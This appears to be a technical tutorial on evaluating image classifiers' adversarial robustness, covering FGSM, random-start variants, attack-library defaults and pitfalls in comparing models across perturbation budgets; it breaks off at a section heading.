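# Measuring the Adversarial Robustness of Image Classifiers with Single-Step and Random-Start Gradient Attacks

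## What an attack measures in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups of researchers independently found an effective way to make such programs fail in 2013, by computing small changes to an input that switched its label. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps returning the correct label despite such changes. Researchers measure it by running an attack, a procedure that searches for a harmful change to each test image, and counting the images that the classifier then mislabels.

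Attacks differ widely in how much computation they need. A single-step attack, such as the well-known fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes one gradient per image and changes the image once. A random-start attack first shifts the image at random; R+FGSM follows this shift with one FGSM-like step. Iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps. Researchers often compare models using the attacks that need little computation, and some of these comparisons concern more than security. In *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), Tran, Zhu and colleagues relied mainly on R+FGSM to argue that training a classifier to err equally often across groups of people makes it easier to attack. How far one can trust such a comparison depends on what the attack's error rate measures.

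### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these by 255 to scale them to the range 0 to 1. The classifier uses a long formula with many adjustable parameters to turn the list into one score per class, and returns the class with the highest score.

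The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over many labelled images, using the gradient to choose the direction of each step. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could be changed, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises.

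An attacker also uses the slope of the loss, but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels. If the slope for one pixel value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, computes all 3,072 slopes in one backward pass through the network. The attacker uses the loss instead of the error count because the error count changes only when the predicted label flips, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the pixels.

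A classifier's prediction changes at the decision boundary, the set of images at which two classes tie for the highest score. Tran and colleagues define an image's distance to the boundary as the largest size up to which a change in any direction leaves the prediction the same.

### The size of the change and the attacker's access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to quantify "slightly", which is to choose a measure of the distance between two images, called a norm, and forbid the attacker to exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget.

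The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any one pixel value. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by at most 8 of its 255 steps, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it restricts the total but lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white gives about 1.73. The ℓ∞ distance of the second change is 1, about thirty times that of the first.

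A very small budget can be enough to change a classifier's label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

These norms are an idealisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which real attackers cropped, masked or blurred their images without computing gradients. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the norm-bounded setting matches real threats poorly. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails in this setting will almost certainly fail in realistic ones too, although success in it does not guarantee robustness elsewhere.

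An evaluation must also specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit images and see the outputs. Such an attacker can still use a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on another model and applies them to the target. Its success depends on how similar the two models are. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that they had trained to resist attack, at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unchanged images and 56.1% under FGSM computed on the model itself. Accuracy was 67.0% when they computed FGSM on an independently trained copy, and 85.6% when they used a copy trained only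 on ordinary images, a drop of just 1.7 percentage points from its accuracy on unchanged images.

### Natural, boundary and robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the definitions that much later work uses. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier returns for image x, let y be the true label, and let δ be a change to the image. For any number of classes:

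- natural error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]
- boundary error at ε = Pr[ f(x) = y, and some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y ]
- robust error at ε = Pr[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

The double bars stand for the chosen norm. Leaving the image alone (δ = 0) is one of the allowed changes, so every natural error is also a robust error. The other robust errors are on images that the classifier labels correctly until someone changes them, and these make up the boundary error. No image falls under both headings, hence

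robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Robust error equals natural error at ε = 0 and never decreases as ε grows, so it is never below natural error. Papers more often report robust accuracy, which is one minus robust error.

Take ten imaginary images and a model A, and suppose that someone knows for each image the smallest change that produces an error.

| Image | Label when unchanged | Smallest harmful change, in steps of 1/255 | Counts at ε = 8/255 as |
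|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | wrong | none needed | natural error |
| 3 | right | 2 | boundary error |
| 4 | right | 5 | boundary error |
| 5 | right | 7 | boundary error |
| 6 to 10 | right | 11, 13, 18, 25, 40 | no error |

Natural error is 2 in 10 and boundary error is 3 in 10, so robust error is 5 in 10. With a budget of 4/255, only image 3 still counts toward boundary error, and robust error drops to 3 in 10. With a budget of 16/255, images 6 and 7 count toward boundary error along with the original three, and robust error is 7 in 10.

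Lowering either natural or boundary error can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are points on a line and the true label alternates between two classes in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips perfectly has a natural error of zero, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points but has no boundary, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible here. A fall in natural or boundary error therefore doesn't imply a fall in robust error, which is their sum.

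Robust error is also an average. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at a given ε gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. In the table, image 3 would count the same whether its smallest harmful change were 1 step or 8 steps.

### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

In the definition of robust error, "some δ" can be any allowed change. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so the number of allowed images can have up to 3,780 digits. Any attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. If an attack finds a change that causes a misclassification, the classifier is not robust on that image, and anyone can verify this by checking the change. If the attack finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have missed one.

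The error rate under an attack is therefore a lower bound on robust error for the images in the test. Accuracy under the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Suppose an attack on model A tries one change per image and succeeds on images 3 and 5 but misses image 4. The evaluator reports a robust error of 4 in 10 when the true figure is 5 in 10. Similarly, the classifier of Mądry and colleagues had an error of 43.9% under white-box FGSM but 54.2% under 20 steps of PGD at the same budget, so its robust error was at least 54.2%.

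Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast evaluation by attack with ordinary testing, where the average loss on held-out images is an unbiased estimate of the true average. An attack's estimate is biased, and the bias always makes the classifier look safer than it is. Adding test images does not remove this bias, because it reduces only the sampling error.

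For small networks, a solver can compute the exact share of images that have an adversarial example within a given budget. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem that a solver can solve exactly. For one classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Across the networks they studied, it also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack. Such proofs quickly require too much computation as networks grow, so attacks remain the usual way to measure robustness.

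An attack can miss a larger share of images on one model than on another, and this bias can change the models' ranking. If it missed the same share on every model, all the scores would be too good by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. Suppose model A has a robust error of 5 in 10. Model B has a natural error of 1 in 10 and a boundary error of 6 in 10 on the same images, so its robust error is 7 in 10. If the attack succeeds on only two of B's six vulnerable images, and on all but one of A's, the evaluator reports 3 in 10 for B and 4 in 10 for A, so the worse model appears better. The order reverses whenever the share of images the attack misses on the weaker model exceeds the share it misses on the stronger one by more than the true gap in robust error. Running the identical attack on both models doesn't prevent this, because it can fail more often on one of them.

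Uesato and colleagues documented such a reversal on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy under the strongest attack in its original evaluation, a transfer attack with FGSM. A classifier trained on PGD examples kept only 47% under a gradient attack. They then attacked both with SPSA, which estimates slopes from small finite changes to the input and so does not need the model's gradients. PixelDefend fell to about 10%. The PGD-trained classifier scored 51%, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. The original comparison was unreliable partly because the two figures came from different attacks, but mainly because the transfer attack on PixelDefend missed most of the adversarial examples that SPSA found.

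Iterative attacks can also misrank models. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compares exact results with PGD on networks whose internal values take only two levels. At one test budget, the network trained with stronger perturbations had higher proven accuracy but lower accuracy under PGD. Even a perfect attack would not always yield one ranking, because the order may depend on the budget ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget in a standard benchmark and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under the ℓ2 norm.

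### Training against an attack, and what an attack costs

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training. In adversarial training, the model learns from adversarial examples that the developer computes as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues state the aim in one formula, where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and E for the average over images and their labels:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

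The attacker tries to find the allowed change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the developer tries to find parameters that keep even that loss small (the outer minimum). No practical attack reliably reaches the maximum, so Tjeng and colleagues describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The loss under the attack can therefore fall during training either because harmful changes have become rare or because the attack has stopped finding them.

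Researchers accept weak attacks mainly because strong ones are slow. A single-step attack needs one gradient per image, computed with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 passes for AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind a leading public ranking of robust models. Adversarial training repeats its attack on every image in every epoch. Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM partly as a way to reduce this computation, since the earlier optimisation method required too much for extensive experiments. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of the default 100 because of limited computing resources, and acknowledges that this let some borderline images escape. FGSM's inventors meant it to demonstrate how linearly neural networks behave. Carlini and colleagues, including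 Goodfellow, advise against ever using it as the only attack in an evaluation.

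## Theory: how single-step and random-start attacks are built

FGSM follows from treating the loss as a linear function of the pixel values. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so an attacker can find the most harmful allowed change using only the gradient at the original image. The loss of a real network is curved, and R+FGSM and related attacks are meant to handle that curvature while still computing only one gradient.

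### Deriving FGSM

Write L(x) for the loss on image x with its true label, and g for the gradient at x, which has one slope per pixel value. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker wants to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every value gives

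δ = ε·sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

Here sign(g) replaces each slope with 1, −1 or 0, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes, and the gain is the rise in the loss that the linear approximation predicts. FGSM makes this change.

For an image with only three values, slopes g = (2, −1, 0.5) and a budget of ε = 0.1, FGSM raises the first value by 0.1, lowers the second by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1. The predicted gain is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. Moving along the gradient itself until the first value reached its limit would make the change (0.1, −0.05, 0.025), with a predicted gain of only 0.2625. FGSM gains more because it uses the full budget on every value, including those with shallow slopes.

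FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, so dividing every slope by a thousand leaves its image unchanged. This matters when a classifier is very confident of the right answer, because its loss is then near zero and its slopes are tiny. But if a slope is so small that the computer rounds it to exactly zero, FGSM does not change that pixel value.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) enforces this by clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. On the 0-to-255 scale, a value of 252 can therefore rise by only 3, even when the budget is 8. Clipping reduces the gain on very bright and very dark images, but under the linear approximation no other allowed change gives a larger gain.

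### When the attack is exact

For some classifiers FGSM finds the worst allowed change every time. Suppose a classifier distinguishes two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by computing a score w·x + b with one weight per pixel value and returning the class that matches the score's sign. Logistic regression is a model of this kind. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), which is a curved function but always rises as y(w·x + b) falls. The most harmful change is therefore the one that lowers y(w·x + b) the most. That change is −εy·sign(w), which is what FGSM produces, and the resulting loss is

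log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues print this formula with y multiplying the whole exponent, which is correct only for y = 1. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Since FGSM is exact here, 99% is the model's robust error at this ε.

With three or more classes, FGSM can miss the worst change even if every class score is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single change usually cannot line up with the weights of every class at once. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by any δ from −1 to 1. Class A is the true class, and its score exceeds class B's by 0.5 + 0.4δ and class C's by 3 − 4δ. At δ = 0, B is closer to A and affects the slope of the cross-entropy loss more than C does, so the slope is slightly negative, at about −0.03. FGSM therefore chooses δ = −1, where A still leads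 B by 0.1 and C by 7, and the label stays the same. At δ = 1, C would lead A by 1, and the label would change.

### Why many small changes add up

A change of 8/255 in one pixel value is nearly invisible and has little effect on the loss, so FGSM's power must come from the number of values it changes. Goodfellow and colleagues made this the core of their linear explanation of adversarial examples. If a linear score has n weights with average magnitude m, FGSM moves the score by εmn. The total effect therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

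Suppose that m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255. FGSM then changes the score by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by about 47 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528. Random changes of the same size have a much smaller effect because their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, and if all the weights have the same absolute size, their typical effect on the CIFAR-10 score is about 0.017, about 55 times smaller than FGSM's.

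Researchers had previously mostly attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues answered that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. An example is the rectified linear unit, which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They took the success of FGSM on many kinds of network as evidence for their view, since the slope at the original image would poorly predict how the loss changes within the budget if the loss curved sharply there.

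The change in score, εmn, grows in proportion to n only if the average weight magnitude m stays fixed. But m may shrink as n grows, because neighbouring pixels in a high-resolution photograph carry much the same information and a model can spread a given amount of weight over more of them. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the change in score grows in proportion to √n, and if m shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the change does not grow at all. The formula therefore explains why a large number of pixels can make a classifier fragile, but it does not imply that doubling the resolution doubles the fragility.

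### How curvature limits a single step

Curvature means that the slopes change as the image changes. To second order, FGSM changes the loss by

ε‖g‖₁ + ½cε²,

where c is the second derivative of the loss along the direction sign(g). The predicted gain grows in proportion to ε and the correction in proportion to ε², so the linear approximation generally becomes less accurate as the budget grows.

If c = −50 in the three-value example, the loss at ε = 0.1 rises by 0.10 instead of the predicted 0.35. The rise peaks at about 0.12 when ε = 0.07, and beyond ε = 0.14 the attack lowers the loss below its value on the unchanged image. Because FGSM always uses the whole budget, its error rate can fall as ε rises, even though robust error never does.

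### Aiming at a class, and other norms

The same derivation works for an attacker who wants a particular wrong label. The attacker computes the loss as if the target class were the true one and moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers it. Step-LL, the single-step least-likely class method, uses the class with the lowest score, y_LL, as the target:

x_adv = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y_LL)).

∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image. In the three-class example above, C is the least likely class at δ = 0, so Step-LL moves the pixel to δ = 1 and succeeds where FGSM failed. Step-LL can also fail where FGSM succeeds. The nearest wrong label for a photograph of a terrier may be another breed of terrier, and a single step towards "container ship" may reach neither class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore describe Step-LL as only an indirect way of raising the loss on the true class. The Step-LL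 formula does not use the true label, so the pattern it adds cannot reveal that label to a model as directly as FGSM's can.

The best step depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one value leaves less budget for the others, so the best linear change is proportional to the slopes: δ = εg/‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the gradient. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best step puts the whole budget on the value with the steepest slope. For g = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best steps under the three norms are as follows.

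| Norm that limits the change | Best change if the loss is linear | Predicted gain | Change in the example | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.35 |
| ℓ2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | 0.23 |
| ℓ1 | ε on the steepest value only | ε times the largest absolute slope | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.20 |

The same ε allows very different amounts of change under each norm, so these gains do not show that the ℓ∞ attack is the best of the three. The ℓ∞ change in the table has an ℓ2 length of 0.173. An ℓ2 attacker with that budget would gain about 0.40, but would have to change the first value by 0.15. The attack library ARES has an FGSM routine that supports all three norms, with a default of ε = 4/255 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, a budget of 4/255 would let one pixel value move by four steps only if no other value moved.

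### R+FGSM

The linear approximation is rough even for a network that was not trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on Inception v3, a standard classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. On 1,000 test images, Step-LL reached on average about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.13. Both figures were lower still for a copy of the network trained on Step-LL examples. A single step can still cause an error because it only has to cross the decision boundary, not maximize the loss.

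For the network trained on Step-LL examples, Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss over a plane through a test image. The loss curved sharply close to the image, and the slope there was a poor guide to where the loss was high further away. Their remedy was to move away from the image at random before computing the gradient. The resulting attack, R+FGSM, has a total budget ε and a random step of size α, with α smaller than ε. Its steps are:

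1. For each pixel value, draw a random number from a normal distribution and keep only its sign, which amounts to tossing a coin.
2. Move each value up or down by α according to its sign. Call the result x′.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′, using the true label.
4. Move each value of x′ by ε − α in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

In one formula, where r is the list of random signs,

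x_adv = x + α·r + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(x + α·r)).

The two steps add up to at most ε, so the result always stays within the budget. The random step has to come first, because a gradient computed at the original image would be just as misleading as FGSM's.

Suppose that ε = 8/255 and α = 4/255, and that the random step moves a pixel value from 120 to 124. If the gradient at x′ is positive, the value ends at 128. If it is negative, the value returns to 120. In general, a value moves by the full ε when the random step and the gradient have the same sign, and by ε − 2α in the gradient's direction when they have opposite signs. Tramèr and colleagues used α = ε/2 in their ImageNet tests, so each value either moved by ε or returned to where it started, apart from clipping. If α is greater than ε/2, a value whose random step opposed the gradient ends up shifted against the gradient overall.

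### The cost of the random step on a linear loss

If the loss is linear within the budget, the gradient at x′ equals the gradient at x and the random step gives the attacker no new information. The gain is

α g·r + (ε − α)‖g‖₁.

Each random sign is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the first term averages to zero and the expected gain is (ε − α)‖g‖₁. When α = ε/2, this is half of FGSM's gain.

In the three-value example, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the eight equally likely sign patterns raise the loss by 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, an average of 0.175. If the label changes once the loss has risen by 0.22, FGSM always succeeds and R+FGSM succeeds in three of the eight cases.

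On a linear loss, R+FGSM matches FGSM only if every random sign agrees with the sign of the gradient for that pixel value. With thousands of pixel values, the result varies little between runs. For 3,072 values with gradients of equal magnitude and α = ε/2, R+FGSM increases the loss by an average of 50% as much as FGSM, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. Repeating the attack with new random signs and keeping the best result would therefore barely help.

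R+FGSM can therefore raise the loss more than FGSM only where the loss is not linear within the budget, so comparing the two attacks is a rough test for curvature. Tramèr and colleagues compared Step-LL with R+Step-LL, which adds the random step in the same way. The random step raised the error rate on all five ImageNet classifiers they tried, three of which had no adversarial training. They concluded that the loss is generally less smooth near the images, even in ordinary networks.

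### A one-pixel example

A one-pixel example shows how a random step can help. Suppose changing the pixel by δ changes the loss by L(δ) = δ − 4δ³, and let ε = 1 and α = 0.5. The slope, 1 − 12δ², is positive for δ between about −0.29 and 0.29 and negative outside that range. The largest increase in loss within the budget is 3, at δ = −1.

| Attack | Path of δ | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 → 1 | −3 |
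| R+FGSM, random start at −0.5 | 0 → −0.5 → −1 | 3 |
| R+FGSM, random start at +0.5 | 0 → 0.5 → 0 | 0 |
| Many small steps from 0 | 0 → about 0.29 | about 0.19 |

The slope at 0 is 1, so FGSM moves the pixel to δ = 1 with a predicted gain of 1, but the loss falls by 3. At both −0.5 and +0.5 the slope is −2, so R+FGSM's gradient step lowers δ by 0.5. Starting from −0.5, this reaches δ = −1, the worst point in the range, while starting from +0.5 leads back to the original image. R+FGSM therefore finds the worst change half the time with a single gradient, and five independent attempts have a 97% chance of finding it at least once.

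An iterative attack that starts at the image itself misses the worst change on this curve. It climbs to the small peak near 0.29 and stays there, or jumps back and forth across it if the steps have a fixed size. Starting PGD at a random point only partly fixes this. With small steps, PGD reaches −1 from any start below about −0.29, which is 36% of the range, and ends at the small peak from any other start. A single run of PGD would therefore find the worst change less often than a single run of R+FGSM on this curve, but ten runs from fresh random starts would find it about 99% of the time.

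The random step must be long enough to leave the region where the slope points the wrong way. With α = 0.25, the slope is still positive at both possible starting points, so R+FGSM ends at 0.5 or 1, with a loss of 0 or −3, and never finds the harmful change. The width of that region varies between images and models, and an attacker does not know it in advance.

### Other noise and longer steps

Later researchers changed the noise, the length of the gradient step, or both. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, give one formula that covers FGSM, R+FGSM and the later variants:

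δ = ψ(η + β·sign(∇L(x + η))).

Here η is the random start, β is the length of the gradient step, and ψ either clips each value of the change to between −ε and ε or leaves it unchanged. FGSM has η = 0 and β = ε. R+FGSM has η = α·r and β = ε − α. The original papers use α differently, with de Jorge and colleagues writing it for the gradient step and Tramèr and colleagues for the random step.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, draw each value of η uniformly from the range between −ε and ε, instead of choosing between two points. They then take a gradient step of 1.25ε and clip the total change to within ±ε. The attack amounts to PGD with a single long step. They designed it to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training, and they argue that R+FGSM may have failed in such training because its changes are all 0 or ±ε, so the model never trains on anything in between.

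To find the expected gain of this attack on a linear loss, take ε = 1 and one pixel value with a positive slope. The value starts at u, uniform between −1 and 1, and ends at u + 1.25 or at 1, whichever is smaller. It reaches the limit of 1 whenever u is above −0.25, which happens 62.5% of the time. In the remaining cases it ends between 0.25 and 1, at 0.625 on average. The expected change is therefore

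0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.86,

so the attack keeps about 86% of FGSM's gain. For a step of any length β up to 2ε, the same calculation gives an expected change of β − β²/(4ε). That is 75% of FGSM's at β = ε and 100% at β = 2ε. A step of 2ε pushes every value to the limit wherever it started, so the random start then affects the result only by changing where the attacker computes the gradient. Wong and colleagues found that training with a step of that length failed completely.

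De Jorge and colleagues propose N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise and no clipping. Each value of η is uniform between −2ε and 2ε, and the gradient step of length ε starts from the noisy image. They argue that random noise and the gradient step share the same budget in the earlier attacks, so more of one leaves less for the other. Clipping N-FGSM's changes back to the budget would reduce its expected gain on a linear loss from 100% of FGSM's to 50%, because clipping removes much of the gradient step from the values that the noise has already moved in the harmful direction.

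| Attack | Random start for each value | Gradient step | Clipped to ±ε | Expected gain on a linear loss (FGSM = 1) | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | no need | 1 | ε |
| R+FGSM with α = ε/2 | −ε/2 or ε/2 | ε/2 | no need | 0.5 | ε |
| Wong and colleagues | uniform from −ε to ε | 1.25ε | yes | 0.86 | ε |
| N-FGSM | uniform from −2ε to 2ε | ε | no | 1 | 3ε |

The last column shows why N-FGSM cannot measure robust error at a budget of ε. On a linear loss, half of the pixel values end up further than ε from where they started, so an error on such an image does not show that a change within the budget can cause one. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as a way to vary the training images, and test the trained models with PGD instead.

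According to de Jorge and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier suggested that random starts help in training because they reduce the ℓ2 length of the total change, and the linear approximation holds better over a shorter distance. The average squared length of the changes made by Wong and colleagues' method is indeed about 0.79 times that of FGSM's. For N-FGSM the ratio is about 2.33, yet models trained with it did not suddenly lose their robustness to PGD, so a shorter change cannot be the whole explanation.

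### The Torchattacks routine called RFGSM

Many researchers run these attacks from a software library, and a library's version can differ from the published attack. Villalba's code for the Hyperion library (Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.rand_fgsm_attack*) closely follows the published attack. It computes one gradient, has no setting for the number of steps, and runs only if α is smaller than ε.

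The RFGSM routine in the library *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) cites the paper by Tramèr and colleagues but lets the user set the number of steps. It takes a random start of size α and then repeated gradient steps of size ε − α, computing a fresh gradient and clipping to the budget at every step. The routine is exactly R+FGSM with one step but becomes an iterative attack with two or more, and Kim's usage example sets two.

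In the current Torchattacks documentation, RFGSM defaults to ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. With these defaults, it is an iterative attack that computes as many gradients as the library's default PGD. Snyk's *How to use torchattacks* reproduces code, apparently from an early version, in which the defaults were ε = 16/255, α = 8/255 and one iteration. A paper that reports "RFGSM" results from this library therefore needs to give the number of steps, or at least the version, so that readers can tell which kind of attack produced them. The library also contains FFGSM, the attack of Wong and colleagues, which has no setting for the number of steps. In FFGSM, α is the gradient step and defaults to 10/255.

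Under Kim's formula, the current defaults give a random move of 2/255 followed by ten gradient steps of 6/255. If the loss is linear, the first gradient step leaves each pixel value either 4/255 or 8/255 from its original value, always in the direction that increases the loss. The average increase in loss is 75% of FGSM's. The second step moves every value to the limit of 8/255, and the remaining eight steps change nothing.

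Computing more gradients does not guarantee a stronger attack when the loss is curved. In the one-pixel example, the same proportions correspond to α = 0.25 and steps of 0.75. From a start at −0.25, the pixel alternates between 0.5 and −0.25. From a start at 0.25, it alternates between 1 and 0.25. Neither start reaches the harmful change at −1 in ten steps, whereas single-step R+FGSM with α = 0.5 reaches it half the time.

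The default α also causes problems at small budgets. If a researcher lowers ε to 2/255 and leaves α at 2/255, the gradient step is zero, and the routine adds only random noise however many steps it takes. At ε = 1/255 the gradient step becomes negative, so each step moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss.

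## Experiments that vary the strength of the attack

Researchers who compare classifiers usually fix the models and the test images, run one attack at several values of ε, and plot the error rate against ε. The curve starts at natural error and gives a lower bound on robust error at every larger budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε in this way. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that 12 of 22 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 still gave results for a single ε, and only five examined a wide range.

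### Reading an error-against-ε curve

Between two budgets, the curve rises by the share of images whose smallest harmful change lies between them, if the attack finds those changes. In the ten-image example above, model A's curve rises by 2 in 10 between 4/255 and 8/255, because the smallest harmful changes for images 4 and 5 are 5 and 7 steps. A steep stretch means many images lie at about that distance from the decision boundary.

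The robust-error curves of two models can cross as the attack budget ε changes. Risse and colleagues ran PGD on small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with various defences. At ε = 1/255, an adversarially trained network had an error of 38%, against 43% for a network trained with a different robust loss. At 8/255, the figures were 92% and 73%. Both budgets are ordinary choices for CIFAR-10, so an evaluation at only one of them could have favoured either network. They also prove that, for any two lists of budgets with no value in common, there are data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget on the first list and the other has the lower robust error at every budget on the second.

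A grid should also include budgets above and below the one used in training. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of some MNIST models changed slope near the training budget, which could mean that training had moved the decision boundary only just beyond that distance.

### Typical grids and the units of ε

For MNIST digits, researchers typically use budgets (ε) of 0.1 and 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and for CIFAR-10 they use 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The MNIST budgets are far larger because digits stay readable under more noise. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read a digit at 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Common budgets for ImageNet are 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Risse and colleagues list no customary budgets for face images. Face photographs normally have the same 256 levels per colour value as CIFAR-10 images,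 so the CIFAR-10 budgets would allow the same change to each value, but that change might be more or less visible.

The same value of ε can represent very different budgets, because developers rescale pixel values before feeding them to a network. Many also standardise them by subtracting the average value and dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows what happens if someone copies ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, from one scale to another without converting it. The last row assumes a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

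| Scale of the model's input | ε that allows a change of 8 steps out of 255 | Steps allowed if ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 8 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 | 4 |
| standardised | 0.125 | 2 |

On the standardised scale, the attacker would get a quarter of the intended budget, so the model would look more robust than it is. If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, one ε also allows a different change in each colour. Scales can differ even within one project. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in an oval on a ballot, trained one network on values from 0 to 255 and others on values from 0 to 1. The attack library Foolbox removes the problem by dividing every distance by the range of the input.

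### A sweep on ImageNet

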